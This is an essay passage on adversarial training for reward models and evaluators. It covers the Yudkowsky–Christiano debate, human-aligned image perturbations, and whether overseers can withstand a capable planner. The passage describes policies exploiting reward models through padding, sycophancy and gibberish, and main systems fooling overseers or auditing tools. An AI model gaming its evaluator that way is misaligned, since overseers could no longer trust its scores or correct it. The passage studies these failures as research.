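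Doubling the search time gives modest protection against an automated search, which can compensate by running twice as long. The last row of the table also shows that high reliability is hard to measure. In a test of 100,033 story continuations, the best and worst of the four classifiers differed by one missed injury.

### Ordinary optimization and fresh attacks

Training against one attack tends to protect against similar attacks. Training on typos helped against gradient-guided word swaps, and an auditor trained on sycophancy also reduced padding. But it is hard to predict which attacks will be similar enough. Sycophancy and padding produced similar activations in the reward model, though they look quite different to a person. KataGo responds differently to two rings on a Go board that look alike to a person.

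Adversarial training also seems to reduce the damage from ordinary optimization more than it reduces the success of a new attack. Tamber and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Natural-sounding swaps still succeeded against their hardened reward model 97% of the time, yet policies trained against reward models hardened in the same way gave somewhat better responses. Bukharin and colleagues report that their own attack stopped working after two rounds of adversarial training, but it starts from ordinary text. The search that found high-scoring gibberish started far from readable text, so a reward model could resist the first attack and still fail against this search.

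An example shows why the two results can differ. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 exploits, and a policy produces each of them once in ten million responses. The policy then hits some exploit about once in 10,000 responses. If adversarial training removes 900 of the exploits, the rate falls to about once in 100,000. If developers stop training the policy after 20,000 responses, the expected number of hits falls from two to 0.2. An attacker's search also takes about ten times as long, but the attacker can continue until it finds one of the 100 remaining exploits.

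Much of the benefit for ordinary training therefore depends on stopping training early enough. The policies in these experiments were small, and most of them trained under a KL penalty. A planner that runs a long search for every decision would get less protection from the same hardening, even if it isn't designed to look for errors.

Carlini argued that researchers should study attackers because an attacker gives an estimate of the worst case. If someone who is trying to cause a failure can't, it won't happen by chance. This holds only if the attacker can reach everything that the ordinary process can reach. The gradient attack by Tiwari and colleagues couldn't reach the empty sentence that ordinary policy training found.

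## What would adversarial training need to withstand a very capable planner?

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether adversarial training could protect an evaluator from a very capable planner. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 prediction of "weird squiggles", which he made in an exchange with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano thought training could probably remove the usual kind of adversarial examples.

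### The 2018 disagreement

Yudkowsky wrote that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He predicted that by the time people were trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, nobody would have a competitive form of gradient-based learning without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence". A stronger training process might not help either. Developers can assume that gradient descent has no aims of its own, but Yudkowsky thought they couldn't assume this of a process powerful enough to reproduce human judgment exactly from labeled examples.

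Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every perturbation of natural images than to correctly classify most. With enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

Both predictions could be true because they are about different inputs. Christiano's covers small changes to natural images, while Yudkowsky's covers anything a powerful search can find, including inputs far from any natural example. A classifier could correctly label every picture within 8/255 of any photograph and still mislabel pictures made by an image generator.

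So far, Yudkowsky's prediction has held even for small changes. Companies are now openly trying to build human-level AI, and small changes still fool the best classifier on RobustBench about one time in five. Christiano's prediction is harder to test because it depends on "enough" capacity and data. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* estimated that a person takes in the equivalent of 9.5 billion video frames in ten years, about a thousand times the number of pictures in a standard training set.

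The same commenter argued that larger models make more human-like mistakes. When an object's shape suggests one label and its texture another, people go by shape 96% of the time and one very large vision model did so 87% of the time. Others in the discussion doubted that scale alone was the cause. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that people were still better than models at recognizing photographs covered by geometric patterns. At one opacity setting, even the best models misidentified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

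### Which attacks count

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against attacks like those it includes, so the trainer has to decide which attacks to include. For images, human perception suggests a natural radius ε for the permitted changes. One participant in the discussion tentatively read the results of Mądry and colleagues as showing that an adversarially trained network's error rate stays almost flat until the changes are nearly large enough to fool people. A trainer could set the radius just below that point.

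Plans have no such natural radius, because adding a zero to a plan can multiply a patient's dose by ten, while two plans that share almost no words may have the same result. Another commenter objected that if the "attacker" is a superintelligence choosing among possible futures, the trainer would apparently have to let it do anything.

The trainer could instead try to cover every plan the planner could carry out, but that set grows with the planner's abilities, so training would have to include plans that no existing system can carry out. The search during training would also have to find every type of error in the value model that the planner's search could find later.

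Image classifiers can disagree with people about pictures outside the chosen set. The classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and that training gave them no direct guidance about pictures changed by more. Even when all ten people gave a picture the same label, each of the four classifiers targeted by the search agreed with them only about half the time. In a simulation where people judged the pictures as one of the classifiers did, that classifier agreed with them 86% to 88% of the time, so much higher agreement was possible. Among the 17 other classifiers, those more resistant to small changes did not agree with people more often.

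*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested the opposite kind of attack, which makes large, visible changes to an image without changing the classifier's answer. The classifier still labeled every picture as before, but an independent model standing in for a human observer recognized only about 49% of them. In a pilot study, five people also did worse than the classifier. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The equivalent for a planner would be a plan that destroys what people value about an outcome without lowering its score.

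### Who supplies the correct answer

Adversarial training on images can give each altered picture the same label as the original. The commenter who asked what the attacker may do pointed out that an unfamiliar state of the world has no similar state that people have already judged.

Asking people to label every adversarial example would be slow. If training goes through 50,000 pictures 200 times and attacks each one every time, it produces 10 million altered pictures, but each keeps its original label. If the inputs were plans and each took a person ten minutes to judge, labeling that many would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 new pairs per round, but they relied on a second reward model instead of people.

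Borrowing labels also works only if the true value stays the same throughout the radius. Another participant doubted that it does for questions such as whether a business plan will be profitable, because a tiny change to a plan can alter people's behavior slightly and the outcome enormously. The reply was that there is still a fact about which plans make money, and a model could learn it even if the boundary is jagged. That is true, but when the boundary is jagged, a plan's label is weak evidence about its neighbors, so the trainer would need far more labels.

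People may also mislabel plans. If a search finds a plan that people overrate, they will label it as good, and training on that label will teach the evaluator to overrate it too.

### Pictures that change people's minds too

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether pictures designed to fool a hardened network also affect people. The experiment bears on both the hope for adversarial training and the worry about labels.

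The researchers attacked one ordinary network and three that had been trained against image changes of size 1, 3 and 10 respectively. Size here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. The attacks used changes of up to 30, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Random changes of that size do not affect what people see.

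Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants chose among nine kinds of animal. In total, 119 people took part. At the largest change, the results were:

- Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people.
- With the network trained at size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal.
- When that network's changes aimed at a particular other animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.
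- Blending in a photograph of the intended animal, within the same limit, did not make people choose it more often.

Varying the display time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet, with people choosing the intended animal 55% of the time.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this result as a hopeful clue that better methods may remove the squiggles. The network had trained only against changes of size 3, but the changes it found at size 30 were meaningful to people, which suggests that its boundaries had moved closer to people's even well outside the training radius. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) also supports this view. It found that even the smallest changes strongly affected the predictions of standard models of brain responses, while hardened models were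 much more stable.

But a network can be sensitive to some of the same changes as people and still have different decision boundaries. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as often as those of a similar hardened network. Reznik and colleagues argue that their results fit this pattern of partial agreement. The animal experiment shows that changes that affect a hardened network's answers often affect people's too, but not that the two would agree about every picture a search can find.

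The commenter who raised the problem of labels took the other reading, that people have adversarial examples of their own and so their labels can't be fully trusted. However, it isn't clear that people in the experiment were making mistakes. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable description of it. Mistakes about values are easier to define, since people can approve a plan and later, knowing more, decide that they were wrong. The experiment also gave people less than a second to look, whereas someone judging an important plan could take weeks.

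That commenter thought that correcting human judgments would require progress on how people should reason about philosophical questions, including what is good. Another participant doubted that this problem has a solution.

### Which alignment methods need a robust evaluator

Not every method puts the same pressure on its evaluator. The subjective ratings in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cover five ways of using a helper model to train or check a main system:

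| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

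Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. This can stop the main system from tricking the people, but the system could still find an answer that fools both the people and their AI assistants.

Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model that imitates people. The model answers harder questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones, and developers train a new model to imitate the combined answers. The copies have little incentive to exploit one another's weaknesses, because they have a reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. But the model may be able to predict accurately which questions would make it fail, and one bad answer can cause errors throughout the chain of questions.

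Auditing tools only check the main system, so training doesn't directly reward fooling them. But some pressure to fool them remains if developers adjust the system after a failed check and try again. If every version is unsafe and has an independent 5% chance of passing, developers who try up to 20 versions have a 64% chance of approving one.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* would count robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still made errors. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, 3 for circling the block after seeing certain stickers on road signs. The car might circle the block, which is annoying, but crashing would still lower its score. An evaluator for a powerful planner could likewise meet this standard with many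 errors, provided that none of them makes a catastrophic plan score higher than every safe one.

Even by that standard, the researchers thought in March 2023 that robustness probably would not be solved before AI transforms society. They gave that a 20% chance, with a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

### A planner and an evaluator that improve together

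If developers improve the evaluator and the planner together, adversarial training might only need to make the evaluator withstand the current planner at each stage, rather than every possible planner. The hope is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

The researchers who advise against pairing an actor with a grader reject this hope, arguing that judging a plan is no longer easier than making one when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. They suspect that a grader with human-level ability could not withstand an actor with the same ability, and see no reason why making both smarter would help. A sudoku is a poor comparison because its rules determine whether any solution is correct. The study by Wen and colleagues is closer to what these researchers fear, because programmers accepted more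 wrong programs after the model was trained for approval.

The best argument that adversarial training could withstand a very capable planner is that the overseer can be trained on the exploits that fool it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that developers usually keep training the overseer while the main system learns, so people can correct it when an exploit appears. It also suggests periodically resetting the main system to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with the current overseer.

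Suppose a policy starts padding its answers at training step 1,000 and people notice at step 1,200. Developers correct the evaluator and restore the policy from step 800, before the padding began. The evaluator can therefore miss padding the first time, as long as it doesn't keep missing it. Developers can also compare the restored policy with the old one, because a large difference in behavior may reveal an exploit that nobody had noticed. In retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting the policy worked better than continuing from an overoptimized one, which gives this approach some support.

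This reply works only if people notice the exploit, the corrections also cover its variations, and mistakes can be reversed. KataGo's developers could correct their program after each defeat, but it kept losing to new shapes of ring. Developers can restore a policy that wrote bad answers during training, but they can't undo a disastrous plan once a planner has carried it out in the world. Improving the planner and evaluator together is therefore more promising for training in a controlled setting than for a planner that runs a new, longer search before each important decision.

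### Image robustness as a small version of alignment

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) cites a 2024 lecture that presented adversarial attacks as "a baby version" of AI alignment. In both vision and alignment, people have an ability they can't write down as rules, such as recognizing a tortoise or judging an outcome. They teach it to a machine through examples, and the machine agrees with them on nearly every ordinary test, but a search can still find its rare failures.

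On this view, vision is the easier problem and has well-established tests, so researchers should solve it on the way to alignment. Carlini, by contrast, advised against alignment plans that depend on a solution.

Fort's defense gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from the network's layers, without adversarial training. An early evaluation reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but a programming error had allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the limit. Using corrected attacks, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) reduced the defense's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Fort reports preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. Adversarial training still does much better on CIFAR-10.

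Some of the successful attacks on Fort's defense also seemed to fool people. An audience at the 2024 lecture saw altered pictures of a house and the sea, along with a short list of possible labels. Most agreed with the model that the pictures showed a road and a mountain. Fort concludes that standard tests sometimes count a change to a picture as an attack even though it also changes what people see. Two pictures shown to a lecture audience can't establish how common this is.

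Even a complete defense against small changes to images would support Christiano's prediction without refuting Yudkowsky's. It would not settle which plans to include in training or who could label them correctly.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the wider disagreement. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposes measuring how quickly robustness and general ability each improve as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen, and if it improves faster, scale may eventually close it. Testing hardened models on inputs far outside their training radius would also help. Optimists would have a stronger case if future classifiers agreed with people about the pictures by Reznik and colleagues as often as people agree with one another, even when the search targets those classifiers directly.

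The amount of computation needed to find a new exploit matters too. Suppose each round of adversarial training multiplied that amount by ten, while the planner's computing power only doubled. After three rounds, finding an exploit would take 1,000 times as much computation, and the planner would have eight times as much available. If the computation needed grew more slowly than the planner's computing power, more rounds would not be enough. Researchers could measure this with a planner and an evaluator on tasks where the correct answer becomes known later, such as writing programs that are graded by thorough hidden tests. The known answers would also let them check how often people's labels were wrong.
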